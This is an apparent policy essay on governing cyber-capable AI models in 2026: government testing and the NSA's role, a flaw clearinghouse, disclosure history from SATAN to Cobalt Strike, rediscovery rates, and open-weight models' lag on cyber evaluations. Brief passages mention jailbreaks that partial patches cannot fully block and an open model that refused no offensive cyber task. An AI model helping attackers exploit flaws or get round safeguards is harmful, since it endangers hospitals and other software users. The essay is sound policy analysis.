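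However, the review lacked almost all of the equities charter's provisions that let outsiders judge a decision. The charter names ten members, lists the criteria, lets the losing side appeal and requires annual totals. The Commerce Department used a law with no category for a British hospital or a foreign engineer at an American security firm, so it cut off defenders along with everyone else. In October, a Lawfare analysis described the result as a licensing system in practice, regardless of what the order said. The Information reported in early November that the administration was still refusing to release information about the testing framework.

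After the order, government officials also told the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a civilian body that had completed more than 40 evaluations, to stop publishing its findings. *Policy Pulse* reported that authority over assessments moved to a classified framework run by the NSA and CISA. The UK's AI Security Institute continued to publish its results, including an estimate in May that the length of cyber tasks AI could complete alone was doubling every 4.7 months. Its example suggests that a government can test dangerous capabilities and still tell the public roughly what it found.

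By August the NSA had a key role in the voluntary testing programme. DiMolfetta (2026) reported in *NSA wants access to 'all' AI models, top official says* that the NSA's deputy director said the agency wanted access to "all" AI models but did not say which companies were taking part. Tucker (2026) reported in *As AI models break free, White House works with firms* that the White House was also working with companies on secret safety measures, and that members of Congress called the administration's approach "ad-hoc". Some details of a safety measure have to stay secret for it to work, but the criteria for deciding who gets a model usually do not.

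### Gold Eagle and the flow of unfixed flaws

The June order also told the Treasury, the White House cyber office, the NSA and CISA to set up a clearinghouse for AI-found flaws. It would keep different groups from scanning the same software, confirm that reported flaws were real and coordinate the distribution of fixes. The White House announced the programme in July under the name Gold Eagle, to help find, prioritise and patch flaws faster (Muncaster, 2026, *US Launches Gold Eagle to Coordinate AI-Driven Vulnerability Management*).

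A clearinghouse could help maintainers a lot. If five companies run similar models on the same library, its volunteers may get five reports of one flaw, and someone has to work out that they match. The clearinghouse could merge the reports, reject the false ones and tell a hospital which of several hundred updates to install first.

Experts interviewed for *AI-powered vulnerability clearinghouse faces deep skepticism, major challenges* (Geller, 2026) thought the government had promised too much, but agreed that the programme could help organisations set priorities. Officials can rank flaws with a fairly small staff, but they cannot write fixes for thousands of products they do not maintain.

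Gold Eagle could also gather many unfixed flaws in one place, with the NSA among the agencies responsible for it. Such a collection could be stolen, as EternalBlue was, or used by the government that holds it, which is the concern with China's rule. The equities charter offers partial protection by exempting flaws that outside researchers report for prompt disclosure, so the board should not normally decide whether to keep them. A short public rule forbidding any agency to use a flaw submitted to Gold Eagle would give companies more certainty. In June, as the clearinghouse was taking shape, *Policy Pulse* found no public information on where AI-found zero-days would go or what legal protection their finders would have.

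### The cryptography findings of December 2026

In early December the same question arose over a more serious kind of weakness. OpenAI and Anthropic had told the government about weaknesses their models had found in cryptography, the mathematics that secures messages, payments and software updates. According to a summary on Digg, The New York Times reported that the NSA had asked both companies to pause this research and limit further work to a small team coordinating with the agency.

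In a joint statement on 5 December, the companies said the weaknesses posed no immediate threat to the public. They did not announce a pause, but said they had restricted access to the findings and were adding safeguards to stop their models from helping develop new attacks. Three days later, the NSA would not say whether it had asked for a pause, DiMolfetta (2026) reported in *NSA is teaming up with AI companies to tackle foreign spying threats*.

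Ordinary disclosure practice is poorly suited to a weakness in a widely used cryptographic method. A browser vendor can release a fix for a flaw in days, but thousands of products may use the same cryptographic method, and replacing it everywhere can take a decade. Spies who recorded encrypted messages before the replacement can still read them afterwards. These are good reasons for a longer embargo than usual, and for telling a government early, because few other bodies can organise so large a replacement.

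They are weaker reasons for stopping the research. The cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser argued that month for careful disclosure but against slowing down, because nobody can assume that discoveries will stay inside one country or a few laboratories. If researchers in another country find the same weakness during a pause, they may be able to read traffic that its owners still think is safe.

The NSA's history in cryptography offers evidence for both sides. In the 1970s IBM designed the Data Encryption Standard to resist a powerful method of attack and, after talking to the NSA, kept the method secret. Academics published it only around 1990, so for years users had a standard that resisted an attack they had never heard of. Later the NSA helped put a random-number generator called Dual_EC_DRBG into federal standards. In 2013, after documents leaked by Edward Snowden suggested that the agency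 had planted a weakness in the generator, NIST advised people to stop using it. Outsiders would have heard the same request to trust the agency in both cases.

Under the equities charter, an agency that finds a weakness in NSA-approved cryptography must report it to the NSA, which is then responsible for submitting it to the board. The NSA, which has the most to gain from a broken cipher, therefore prepares the case for or against fixing it. The charter governs only federal agencies, so it gives the NSA no authority to tell a private company to stop looking for such weaknesses.

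### A reviewer that also attacks

This conflict of interest is the main objection to government review, and it may be greater for models than for flaws. An agency that argues for keeping one flaw secret is protecting one exploit, but defenders who widely use a cyber-capable model could remove many exploits at once. AI may shrink the supply of exploits that governments rely on, as Ofonagoro (2026) reported in *AI Could Shrink the Supply of Exploits Governments Rely On*. An agency that carries out attacks would then have a reason to favour slow, narrow release even where wide release would make the public safer. If the agency had a model for up to 30 days before its release, it would also have time to search for flaws before everyone else.

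Nobody has shown that either motive shaped a decision in 2026. The public explanations for the June restrictions concerned misuse by others, and the companies had been restricting their own models since the spring. But because the criteria and most of the findings are secret, outsiders can't rule it out, and defenders who suspect it may hesitate to report flaws to a government clearinghouse.

Defenders of the process answer that only a government has the information to weigh disclosing a flaw against keeping it secret. The NSA may know that a foreign service is already exploiting a flaw, or that a flaw gives the only view into a group planning an attack, while a software company knows neither. When the White House published the charter, it defended keeping some capability for use against "extremely capable actors whose actions might otherwise go undiscovered and unchecked". A rule that forced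 agencies to disclose every flaw would give up that intelligence while rival states kept theirs.

This reply is persuasive about single flaws but less so about models, because the government doesn't see everything relevant to a model's release. Developers hold records of what users ask for, know how often their safeguards fail and hear from the maintainers who receive vulnerability reports. Hospitals and water companies know how quickly they can install a fix. Officials would need all of this information to judge a release well, so the government's secret knowledge is a reason to give it a voice but doesn't settle who should have the final say.

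It also doesn't explain why an agency that carries out cyberattacks should run the procedure. Schwartz and Knake's proposal to move the secretariat would also work for model testing. A civilian body could run the tests and publish general results, as the UK institute does, and the NSA could submit classified evidence to it like any other agency. The obvious American candidates are the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, which would need permission to resume publishing, and CISA, which lost roughly a third of its staff in 2025. Until one of them has enough staff, the government will depend on the NSA for much of the expertise, so a published time limit on each restriction would do more to limit the conflict than changing which agency runs the process.

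## Whether releasing a model is like disclosing a flaw

All sides in this debate borrow from vulnerability disclosure. Supporters of restricted access draw on the embargo, and supporters of wide release draw on full disclosure. The Comcast group, whose paper Aspen Digital published, wants to copy the field's shared rules and concluded that frontier AI "should be no different."

Disclosing a flaw reveals one fact about one piece of software, but people can use a released cyber-capable model to find new flaws for as long as anyone writes software. The record on disclosure mostly concerns individual flaws, so its lessons may not all apply to models.

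### Findings and finders

A disclosed flaw becomes harmless once every user has installed the fix, but a released model that finds flaws stays dangerous because programmers keep adding new ones. The danger to a particular program can still shrink a lot if its maintainers use the model too. Suppose programmers add five findable flaws a month, and maintainers take two months to find each one and get a fix installed. About ten flaws are then open at any time. If the maintainers check new code with the model before shipping it and catch four flaws in five, only about two are open. In a program that nobody maintains any more, every flaw stays open. The lasting danger is a reason for caution about releasing such a model, and the caution matters most for old and abandoned software.

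A researcher who finds a flaw also has an obvious party to tell, the software's maker, and the embargo can end when the maker has a fix. A model affects every maker at once, including thousands who have never heard of it, so no single fix can mark the end of an embargo. Someone has to choose which makers get early access and when that period ends. This supports giving access in stages, but it also supports the demand for public rules, because reporting a bug involves no comparable choice.

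Releasing a model can be safer or more dangerous than disclosing a flaw, depending on how much control the developer keeps. Hosted access is easier to control than a published flaw because the developer can monitor and revoke it. Releasing a model's weights is as irreversible as publishing a flaw, and the model can be used on far more software than a single flaw affects.

A model can help maintainers repair flaws, while a vulnerability report leaves them to do that work themselves. Of the differences between the two, this one most favours wide release, though maintainers still need someone to review the fix.

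### Shevlane and Dafoe's framework

AI researchers were borrowing ideas from computer security well before models could find many software flaws. In February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2, a model that wrote plausible text, but held back the larger versions because people might use them to mass-produce fake news and reviews. It released them in stages and called this "an experiment in responsible disclosure", borrowing the last two words from computer security. Its critics used security arguments too. A team at the University of Washington published Grover, a model built to generate fake news, arguing that malicious people could easily build their own and that defenders needed to study the threat. Two master's students at Brown University replicated GPT-2 and published their version. One of them noted that security researchers often delay publication by only about a month, while OpenAI was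 waiting several.

In *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge*, Shevlane and Dafoe (2020) objected that people who applied arguments for vulnerability disclosure to AI assumed that knowledge of an attack helps defenders more than attackers, when they needed to show it. The paper sets out the factors that determine which side benefits more.

| Factor | What to ask |
|---|---|
| Counterfactual possession | Would attackers or defenders get the knowledge anyway? |
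| Absorption and application | Can they understand it and use it, and what else would they need? |
| Resources for finding solutions | How many more people will work on a defence after publication? |
| Availability of solutions | Does an effective defence exist? |
| Cost of spreading the solution | How easily can the defence reach everyone who needs it? |

The first two factors apply to both sides, and the other three determine how much defenders gain. Publication makes the most difference to people who are skilled enough to use the knowledge but not to discover it themselves, a group Shevlane and Dafoe place in a "Goldilocks zone". The zone includes more highly skilled people when only a handful of the world's best scientists could have made the discovery, and less skilled people when using the knowledge takes almost no skill, as with ready-made exploit code.

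This framework supports disclosing software flaws. Vendors can often write a patch within weeks, the patch removes the flaw completely, and many programs update themselves. Attackers also have a fair chance of finding the flaw on their own, so secrecy protects less. Shevlane and Dafoe considered this a reasonable argument for disclosure, at least after the vendor has had time to prepare a patch.

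Flaws in other fields are harder to fix. In 2003 a researcher with a computer security background showed how to work out a building's master key from an ordinary key. He conceded that the only complete remedy was to replace the whole system with one that had no master key, and locksmiths called him irresponsible. Shevlane and Dafoe thought that many misuses of AI resembled the master key more than the software flaw, because they exploit social habits. Criminals had recently used AI to imitate a chief executive's voice on the telephone, and nobody can patch people's habit of recognising each other by voice. Software that detects AI-generated speech might help, but companies would have to monitor calls to use it, and attackers can train their systems to evade it. Shevlane and Dafoe tentatively concluded that publishing AI research would on balance harm security in a significant fraction of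 cases, and more often than publishing software flaws would.

### Where flaws found by AI fit

When a model finds a flaw in a browser, the browser's maker can patch it like any other software flaw, so Shevlane and Dafoe's main reason for caution does not apply to that flaw.

The disclosure analogy does apply to flaws in the AI systems themselves, such as ways round a model's safeguards. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, found in *Securing AI* that patches for machine-learning systems often fix a flaw only partly and make the system more expensive or less useful. Moussouris made a similar complaint about repairing Fable 5's safeguards. A researcher who publishes a jailbreak may therefore give attackers a method the developer cannot fully block.

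Releasing the model is a harder case, because the framework's favourable result for software depends on conditions that suit single flaws. A maintainer who can patch one flaw in two weeks may need a year to patch fifty. The Goldilocks zone, which covers attackers who can use what is released but could not have produced it themselves, is also unusually wide. Very few organisations can train a leading cyber-capable model, and people need little skill to use one that writes exploits on request. Shevlane and Dafoe noted that publishing a model's weights is especially useful to people who cannot afford to train their own. This includes most hospitals and most criminals, but hospitals must also get their fixes installed.

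Their treatment of counterfactual possession also weakens a popular argument for wide release, that attackers will get capable models whatever any one developer does. They count the chance that attackers will make a discovery themselves, but not the chance that another research group will soon publish it, because then every group could justify publishing by pointing to the next. They want researchers to ask instead what decision they would want the whole field to make. The argument for wide release often relies on some other developer's future open-weight release, which by this reasoning should not count.

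Shevlane and Dafoe's rule is less convincing when the field cannot make a joint decision. An American company has no say over what a Chinese laboratory publishes, and once an open-weight model is available, later restraint cannot take away attackers' access to it. A sensible compromise is for a developer to count only the models that attackers can already download, and so to loosen its restrictions when comparable open models appear, not before.

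### SATAN and the attacks that did not come

The security field has previously released tools that find flaws, and these are a closer precedent for releasing a model than disclosures of individual flaws are. On 5 April 1995 the programmers Dan Farmer and Wietse Venema published SATAN, a free tool that scanned computers on a network for weaknesses. They had planned to release it in stages. *Summary*, a post to a mailing list for system managers, reproduced their timetable, which gave SATAN to selected expert sites on 24 February, selected major sites on 15 March, and everybody on 5 April.

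Farmer's employer, Silicon Graphics, wanted tighter control. He told Farrow (2014), in *Interview with Dan Farmer*, that the company said he could give the program only to its customers, help turn it into a product, drop it, or leave. He left. By then, according to Pessimists Archive's *Before MYTHOS, SATAN* (2026), the hacker Kevin Mitnick had stolen a copy, so limiting access to the program had already failed.

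Many people expected the release of SATAN to be a disaster. A market analyst compared it to mailing automatic rifles to 5,000 random addresses. Donn Parker, a veteran security expert, predicted that the internet would be "completely wrecked in a sea of information anarchy", six years before Culp also used the phrase "information anarchy". CIAC, the US Energy Department's computer incident team, was more measured. It told administrators that the safety of any system would depend on who used SATAN on it first, which is essentially the modern argument for giving defenders a head start.

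Time's *The Devil in the Network* reported that people downloaded tens of thousands of copies of SATAN in two days, and that no wave of attacks had followed by the end of the week. Klaus (1995), in *SATAN ATTACKS EVERYWHERE*, mocked the panic and pointed out that the program needed 32 megabytes of memory, a lot at the time. He had written a rival scanner, so he was not neutral. A month after the release, Parker conceded that his predictions had not yet come true.

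The longer record also shows some misuse but no catastrophe. SATAN appears in CERT/CC's files on 21 of the roughly 4,300 incidents it handled through the end of 1995. That is a minimum, since staff did not record attackers' tools systematically and many victims never reported anything. Pethia, who managed CERT/CC, told a Senate subcommittee in 1996 that easy-to-use tools let even "technically naive" intruders search the internet for vulnerable machines.

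There is also little evidence that releasing SATAN improved security. Twenty months after the release, Farmer (1996) reported in *Conclusions and Recommendations* on a survey of 1,734 computers that ran the websites of banks, newspapers and other prominent organisations. About 65% had significant weaknesses, and an intruder could have broken into 31% with almost no effort. In a random comparison group of 469, 33% had significant weaknesses. Farmer described these numbers as upper limits. The scans could easily have been mistaken for an attack, yet he received only three e-mails about them, according to *Testing methodology*. Without a similar survey from before the release, nobody can tell whether SATAN improved security, but free access to a good scanner had not led most of these organisations to fix their weaknesses.

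Pessimists Archive, in an essay sponsored by the free-speech group FIRE, likens the alarm over SATAN to the alarm over Mythos. The reactions were similar, but SATAN mostly checked for weaknesses that specialists already knew about. Bill Cheswick of Bell Laboratories defended its release on that ground, telling Time, "The bad guys already have these tools." By contrast, few attackers had anything like Mythos in April 2026.

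### A fuzzer under embargo

A fuzzer resembles a cyber-capable model more closely, because it finds flaws that nobody knew about. It feeds a program huge numbers of odd inputs and records which ones make the program crash. On 1 January 2011, the Google researcher Zalewski released a fuzzer called cross_fuzz (*Announcing cross_fuzz, a potential 0-day in circulation, and more*, 2011). It had helped find about one hundred bugs across all the browsers on the market. Many were exploitable, and the tool was still finding more.

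Zalewski had in effect applied coordinated disclosure to a tool that finds flaws. He shared it privately with Microsoft and other vendors in mid-2010, according to Softpedia's *Internet Explorer Possibly Hit by New Zero-Day Vulnerability* (2011). By his account in ITPro's *IE zero-day leaked to China?*, Microsoft then asked him to delay the release "indefinitely", and he refused because it had not explained why it could not have investigated the problems sooner. The two sides disagreed about the timeline. An indefinite delay makes some sense for a tool that keeps finding flaws, because no single fix completes the work, but it also removes the deadline that makes a vendor hurry.

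The secrecy was already failing. A developer working on another browser had accidentally revealed the tool's web address, and Google's search engine had indexed the files. On 30 December Zalewski saw searches from an address in China for two function names tied to an unfixed Internet Explorer flaw. eWeek's *Microsoft, Google Researcher Tangle on Security Disclosure* reported that nothing else on the internet mentioned those names then, and he took the searches as a sign that somebody else had found the flaw. Within days of the release, Ullrich (2011) noted a newly reported Internet Explorer flaw in *After cross_fuzz leak* and expected such reports from a tool like this. Because he was counting reports rather than attacks, the episode is better evidence of how hard it is to keep a bug-finding tool secret than of the harm of releasing one.

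### Metasploit and ready-made exploits

Metasploit, a free framework first released in late 2003, packages exploits as modules so that testers do not have to write their own. Critics feared that it would equip unskilled attackers, often called script kiddies. Ramirez-Silva and Dacier (2007), in *Empirical Study of the Impact of Metasploit-Related Attacks*, looked for traces of Metasploit in nearly four years of data from about 50 honeypot sites in 30 countries. They ran Metasploit's exploits against their own honeypots in a laboratory, recorded the traffic, and searched for similar patterns in the data from the sites.

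Attacks peaked the day after a new module came out and faded within a day or two. Some began before publication. Ramirez-Silva and Dacier had expected a slow rise and fall as amateurs heard about each module, but they concluded that organised groups were watching for new releases and trying them at once across the world. However, their main filters kept only traffic that peaked within five days of a release, which would have excluded most of any slower use by amateurs. The study also recorded only a small number of attacks. It shows that some attackers moved very fast but provides little evidence of how many others used the modules later.

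A much larger study from 2021, Cyentia Institute's *Prioritization to Prediction, Vol. 7*, used data from nearly 500 organisations. When exploit code came out before the patch, attacks started 98 days earlier on average. Defenders took longer to fix such flaws, averaging 63 days compared with 53 for others. Among flaws that attackers used, those with public exploit code saw nearly 15 times as much activity.

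Some of that gap probably arises because researchers write exploits for the same flaws that attackers find most attractive. Cyentia Institute's *I once called vuln researchers NVPs are they MVPs instead* raises another possibility, that public code lets defenders detect attacks they would otherwise have missed. The researchers looked for that effect and found little evidence of it, according to Help Net Security's *When exploit code precedes a patch, attackers gain a massive head start*. About two-thirds of the flaws that attackers exploited had no known public code, but the other third drew so much more activity that they probably accounted for most of the attacks.

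These results seem to conflict with Mitra and Ransbotham's finding that premature disclosure does not appear to increase the total number of attacks. One explanation is that they studied the disclosure of flaws, while the 2021 study looked at working exploit code, which saves attackers much more effort. Culp and Schneier both opposed handing out easy exploits, and many researchers since have compromised by describing a flaw but withholding the code. If the explanation is right, cyber-capable models make that compromise less useful, because an attacker with a good model can turn the description into code.

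### Cobalt Strike and vetted sale

Cobalt Strike, developed in 2012, is the best precedent for restricted access. It imitates an intruder inside a network so that companies can test their defences. Its maker sells it to vetted customers, but criminals have downloaded pirated copies of older versions from illegal marketplaces.

In 2021, attackers used a pirated copy against Ireland's Health Service Executive and took over more than 80% of its IT system, according to Microsoft. Criminals also used such copies in attempts to infect roughly 1.5 million devices over two years. TechTarget reported that Microsoft had linked ransomware groups using pirated copies to more than 68 attacks on healthcare organisations in more than 19 countries. These figures show that criminals found the tool useful, but not how many attacks they would have carried out with another tool.

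In 2023 Microsoft, a healthcare security association and Fortra, which had bought Cobalt Strike in 2020, began seizing the internet domains that criminals used with pirated copies and sending automated takedown notices to hosting companies. The Record's *Malicious use of Cobalt Strike down 80% after crackdown, Fortra says* reports Fortra's claim that the number of unauthorised copies in use fell by 80% over two years. Fortra has an interest in that count, and criminals may have switched to other tools. Still, the campaign suggests that some control can be regained after a leak, though it began more than a decade after the product's launch.

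Vetting failed for Cobalt Strike because customers received a file that other people could copy. Customers of a hosted model never receive the model, so vetting should work better unless someone steals the weights. Stolen or open weights would be harder to track down than pirated copies of Cobalt Strike. Those copies communicated with servers that investigators could find and shut down, but an attacker can run a model on a private computer to search for flaws without contacting anyone.

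| Lesson from the record | One finding | Hosted model | Open weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tell the people who can repair the software first | Yes, the maker | Yes, but someone must choose among many makers | Only before release |
| Set a date for ending secrecy | Yes | Yes, for each widening of access | Yes, as a warning to defenders |
| A fix ends the danger | Yes, once users install it | No, but the developer can withdraw access | No |
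| Secrecy protects little if attackers already have the knowledge | Yes, and AI makes this more likely | Yes, once they have a comparable model | Yes, counting only models already available |
| Vetting limits misuse | Only during the embargo | Yes, with monitoring | No |
| Attackers quickly adopt ready-made tools | Mainly when exploit code is public | For whatever gets past the safeguards | Yes |

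## How long a head start lasts

Defenders lose a head start when attackers find the same flaws or get a model that can find them. Attackers can rediscover a single flaw at any time, even the day after a defender reports it. If they get a comparable model, every flaw it can find is exposed at once. Researchers have studied rediscovery since 2004, and their estimates of the share of flaws rediscovered within a year range from about 6% to 22%. They have only recently begun to measure how quickly freely available models catch up in hacking ability.

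### Rescorla's case against looking for flaws

Most security specialists assume that finding and fixing flaws makes software safer. Rescorla pointed out in *Is finding security holes a good idea?* (2004) that whether it does depends on how likely attackers are to find the same flaws.

When a researcher reports a flaw and the vendor releases a fix, attackers learn about the flaw too, and they attack everyone who has not installed the fix. Call the damage from those attacks *C*pub. If the researcher stays silent and nobody else ever finds the flaw, it does no damage. If an attacker does find it, users first suffer secret attacks, which cost *C*priv. Somebody eventually notices, the vendor releases a fix, and users suffer *C*pub as well. If *p* is the probability that an attacker finds the flaw, reporting it reduces the expected damage only when

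*p* × (*C*priv + *C*pub) > *C*pub

Suppose attacks after publication would cost $10 million and secret attacks beforehand $2.5 million. Reporting the flaw then pays only if *p* is above 80%. If automatic updates cut the damage after publication to $1 million, the threshold falls to about 29%. Rescorla recommended faster patching partly for this reason.

Rescorla then tried to estimate *p* from public records. If a program contains few flaws, researchers should find new ones less often over time because fewer remain. He looked for such a decline in four operating systems, including Windows NT 4.0 and Solaris 2.5.1, and found no clear one in any of them. He also grouped 1,391 flaws by when programmers had introduced them. Of the groups for 1997 to 2000, only the 1999 group showed a clear decline. Even by his most favourable estimate, finding half of a program's flaws took about two and a half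 years.

Rescorla inferred that two people would rarely find the same flaw because there were so many. He concluded that the evidence did not justify the effort people were putting into finding and publishing flaws, though he did not claim to have proved the effort useless. He also exempted research into new kinds of flaws and into ways of finding flaws automatically.

His inequality applies to cyber-capable models with little change. Giving defenders such a model leads to thousands of fixes, and attackers can learn about a flaw from each one. Users end up safer only if attackers would have found a good share of those flaws anyway.

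### Whether software runs out of flaws

In 2005, Ozment replied to Rescorla in *The Likelihood of Vulnerability Rediscovery and the Social Utility of Vulnerability Hunting* by counting flaws that more than one person had found independently. Microsoft sometimes credited several people with the same flaw in its security bulletins, and Ozment checked with the finders or in their published reports that they had worked separately. Of 182 flaws credited to outsiders from 2002 to 2004, at least 14, or 7.7%, had two or three independent finders. The true rate was probably higher, because Microsoft usually released a fix within three months, after which people had little reason to report the flaw again.

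Ozment also criticised Rescorla's data. The database Rescorla used often gave the wrong date for a flaw's introduction or discovery, and nobody knew how many people had been looking for flaws. To get better dates, Ozment traced flaws in OpenBSD through the project's record of changes to its code.

Ozment and Schechter's *Milk or Wine* (2006) extended that work to seven and a half years and fifteen versions of OpenBSD, asking whether software spoils or improves with age. About 61% of the lines in the latest version dated from before the study began, as did 62% of the reported flaws, and people found flaws in this old code at a declining rate. *Does OpenBSD and Firefox's Security Improve with Time?*, by Shi, Zou and colleagues, later covered 22 years of OpenBSD and nine of Firefox. It found that both had become more secure, but that today's developers do not necessarily write safer code than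 their predecessors. *The Benefits of Vulnerability Discovery and Bug Bounty Programs* (2023), a study of Chromium and Firefox, used the probability of rediscovery to measure how hard a flaw is to find, and concluded that finding and patching flaws makes it harder for attackers to find others.

These results are a fairly good answer to Rescorla for the methods people used at the time. But the flaw that Claude Mythos Preview found in OpenBSD in 2026 was in the code for almost all of the 22 years that Shi and colleagues studied. A falling rate of discovery can mean that few flaws remain, or that people have found most of what their current methods can find. In the second case, a new method can find many more flaws in code that looked almost clean.

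The underlying disagreement among security specialists is over whether flaws are sparse or dense. Schneier argued in 2014 that they are dense, so two searchers seldom find the same one. The same year, the security analyst Dan Geer argued that they are sparse enough for the US government to corner the market by buying them.

A head start is more valuable when there are fewer flaws to find. Suppose defenders and attackers each find 500 flaws in the same software, picked at random from all those their methods could reach. If there are 1,000 such flaws, defenders will have found about 250 of the attackers' 500, so fixing everything they found halves what attackers can use. If there are 10,000, only about 25 will match, and attackers keep about 475. Having fewer flaws also makes it riskier to leave one unfixed, because attackers are more likely to find it.

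In practice, nobody searches at random. Ozment listed several reasons people find the same flaws: they use similar tools, concentrate on the small part of a program that handles security, and rush to look for any newly discovered type of mistake. AI strengthens the first reason, because thousands of people may use the same few models. Two groups running similar models could find many of the same flaws, even in software with a huge number of flaws.

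### Why two studies from 2017 disagree

*Zero Days, Thousands of Nights* (Ablon and Bogart, 2017), a report for the research organisation RAND, examines a private group's collection of 207 working exploits from 2002 to 2016. Outsiders rarely see such collections. The report calls the group BUSBY, a pseudonym, and describes its collection as fairly typical of what a sophisticated government might hold. Ablon and Bogart checked how many of the underlying flaws somebody else had found and made public.

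By the end of the period, about 40% of the flaws had become public. An organisation that keeps exploits would regularly discard those that had become public, so Ablon and Bogart also calculated the share lost over shorter periods. The median was 5.76% for a year and 0.87% for 90 days. Exploits lasted an average of 6.9 years after the group first found the flaw, although a quarter lasted less than about a year and a half. No feature of a flaw reliably predicted how long it would last, but the sample was too small to rule out moderate differences.

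In *Taking Stock* (2017), Herr, Schneier and Morris used vendors' records of 2,679 flaws, nearly all of high or critical severity, to count how often a second party reported the same flaw. The paper's first version included some duplicates that Google's automatic testing system had filed against its own reports. After checking the records by hand and removing these duplicates, Herr and colleagues put the overall rate at 12.7%.

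| | Ablon and Bogart | Herr and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Flaws | 207 that a private group had exploited | 2,679 reported to software makers |
| Software | Mostly closed, especially Microsoft's | Chrome, Firefox, Android and OpenSSL |
| Rediscovery means | Somebody else makes the flaw public | A second party reports it before the fix |
| Main result | 5.76% in a typical year | 10.8% for Chrome, 14.0% for Firefox, 21.9% for Android |

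Much of the gap comes from what each study counted. BUSBY's researchers looked for flaws that would stay secret and useful, often using different techniques than people who report flaws to vendors. Reported flaws are a broader mix and probably include more easy ones. Figures from Bugcrowd, a company that runs bug bounties, also suggest that easy or minor flaws attract more duplicate reports. Its duplicate rate was 16.9% for the most severe flaws and 28.1% for the next level down.

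The RAND report's headline figure of 5.76% a year also looks low against its own estimate that flaws last 6.9 years on average. If flaws become public at a constant rate, that lifespan implies that about 13.5% become public each year, more than double the 5.76%. The two calculations used different samples, and the headline figure is a median, which gives no extra weight to the years when the most flaws became public. The 5.76% figure is therefore better read as a low estimate than as the settled rate for secret stockpiles.

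Neither study measured how often adversaries find the same flaws and keep quiet, which is what defenders most want to know. Lawfare's *Adding Data to the VEP Debate* pointed out that critics of secrecy worry about these hidden discoveries, but the RAND data cover only flaws that became public. Herr and colleagues' data have the same gap, because criminals don't report the flaws they find to Google. Herr and colleagues also suspected that poor record-keeping made their rates too low. For example, two teams found Heartbleed within days of each other, but OpenSSL's records credit only one.

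### What the rates mean for 1,500 unfixed flaws

Suppose defenders have reported 1,500 serious flaws, roughly the number confirmed by May 2026 in Mythos Preview's search of open-source projects, and nobody has fixed any of them yet. If other people find a share *r* of them each year at a constant rate, the number rediscovered after *d* days is

1,500 × (1 − (1 − *r*)^(*d*/365))

The calculation assumes that defenders report all the flaws on the same day, that every flaw is equally easy to find, and that no fix arrives in the meantime. The 50% rate in the table is invented. The last two rows apply the pattern that Herr and colleagues measured for Chrome and Android, where rediscovery was much faster at the start.

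| Rediscovery rate | Rediscovered in 30 days | Rediscovered in 90 days |
|---|---|---|
| 5.7% a year | 7 | 22 |
| 13.5% a year | 18 | 53 |
| 50% a year | 83 | 236 |
| Chrome's pattern | 104 | 143 |
| Android's pattern | 209 | 303 |

Chrome's overall rediscovery rate is only about twice the RAND figure, but Chrome has fifteen times as many rediscoveries in the first month. More than 60% of the duplicates for both Chrome and Android arrived within a month of the first report. One likely reason is that people often look in the same place at the same time, for instance because a new tool or a recent flaw draws them there.

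Shortening a disclosure deadline prevents fewer rediscoveries when most of them happen early. If rediscoveries came at a constant rate, cutting the deadline from 90 days to 30 would prevent about two-thirds of those that happen under embargo. On Chrome's pattern, with most rediscoveries in the first few weeks, it would prevent only 27%. The true figure for Chrome may lie in between. Duplicate reports stop once a fix comes out, so Herr's data show fewer of them in the later months than there would have been if the flaws had stayed open.

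Only some rediscoveries are dangerous, since the second finder may be another defender. If attackers made a tenth of the 236 rediscoveries in the table, they would know of about 24 flaws. A determined attacker needs only one that works against the right target, but 24 is a much smaller problem than 236 for the people deciding what to fix first.

Project Zero and Anthropic both gave more frequent rediscovery as a reason for the shorter deadlines they announced in November 2026. Silvanovich said that a flaw reported in 2026 posed a much higher immediate risk than one reported a year earlier. Both organisations report large numbers of flaws and hear from vendors when somebody else has reported the same one, so their statements are worth taking seriously. But neither published a rediscovery rate, so the statements don't show whether it has risen from 10% to 15% or to 50%. Over a six-month head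 start, about 117 flaws would be rediscovered at 15% and 439 at 50%.

### How far open-weight models trail

Defenders' head start shrinks gradually as others find the same vulnerabilities, but the release of an open-weight model as capable as the one defenders have been using could eliminate most of it in a day.

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) measured the delay in the summer of 2026. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* compared two Chinese open-weight models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, with closed models released earlier. One set of tests had 70 separate tasks, from problems for a technically minded beginner to ones that need an expert with ten years' experience. The other tests were simulated attacks on whole networks, including the 32-step attack that Mythos Preview had been the first model to complete.

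In October Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* reported a later estimate from the research group's own cyber index, this time for the newer GLM-5.3.

| Test | Open-weight model | Closed model or models it matched | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| AISI, separate tasks | GLM-5.2 | Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex | 4 months |
| AISI, separate tasks | DeepSeek V4-Pro | Claude Opus 4.5 | 5 months |
| AISI, 32-step attack | GLM-5.2 | Claude Opus 4.5 | Just under 7 months |
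| AISI, 32-step attack | DeepSeek V4-Pro | None; scored below Claude Sonnet 4.5 | More than 7 months |
| Epoch AI, cyber index | GLM-5.3 | The best closed models at the time | 6–7 months |

In AISI's internal tests, the lag had been six to ten months for most of 2025, so the gap seemed to be narrowing. Epoch AI's October figure is at the upper end of AISI's new range, but the two groups used different tests, so this does not show that the gap has widened again. Open models seem to be further behind on hacking than on other work. Epoch AI estimates that they have lagged by an average of four months in general ability since January 2026.

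The longer lag on the simulated attack may matter most to a defender, because a model that can solve separate problems but fails partway through a long attack still needs a skilled person to direct it. GLM-5.2 kept pace with Opus 4.6 up to step 11 and then stalled. AISI treated this result as weaker evidence than the results on separate tasks, because it came from only a few simulated networks, and AISI could not tell whether the model lacked hacking skill or the ability to keep to a plan. AISI also made no special effort to improve the open models' performance, so attackers who did might get further.

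Some commentators thought the head start was over by June. Uren (2026), in *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot*, argued that freely available models had closed the gap, and thought the same belief lay behind a warning from the cybersecurity agencies of the Five Eyes, an intelligence alliance of five English-speaking countries. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* reported that the nonprofit SaferAI had evaluated GLM-5.2 and found it only a few months behind GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 on cyber and biology tasks. GLM-5.2 refused none of the offensive cyber tasks it was given.

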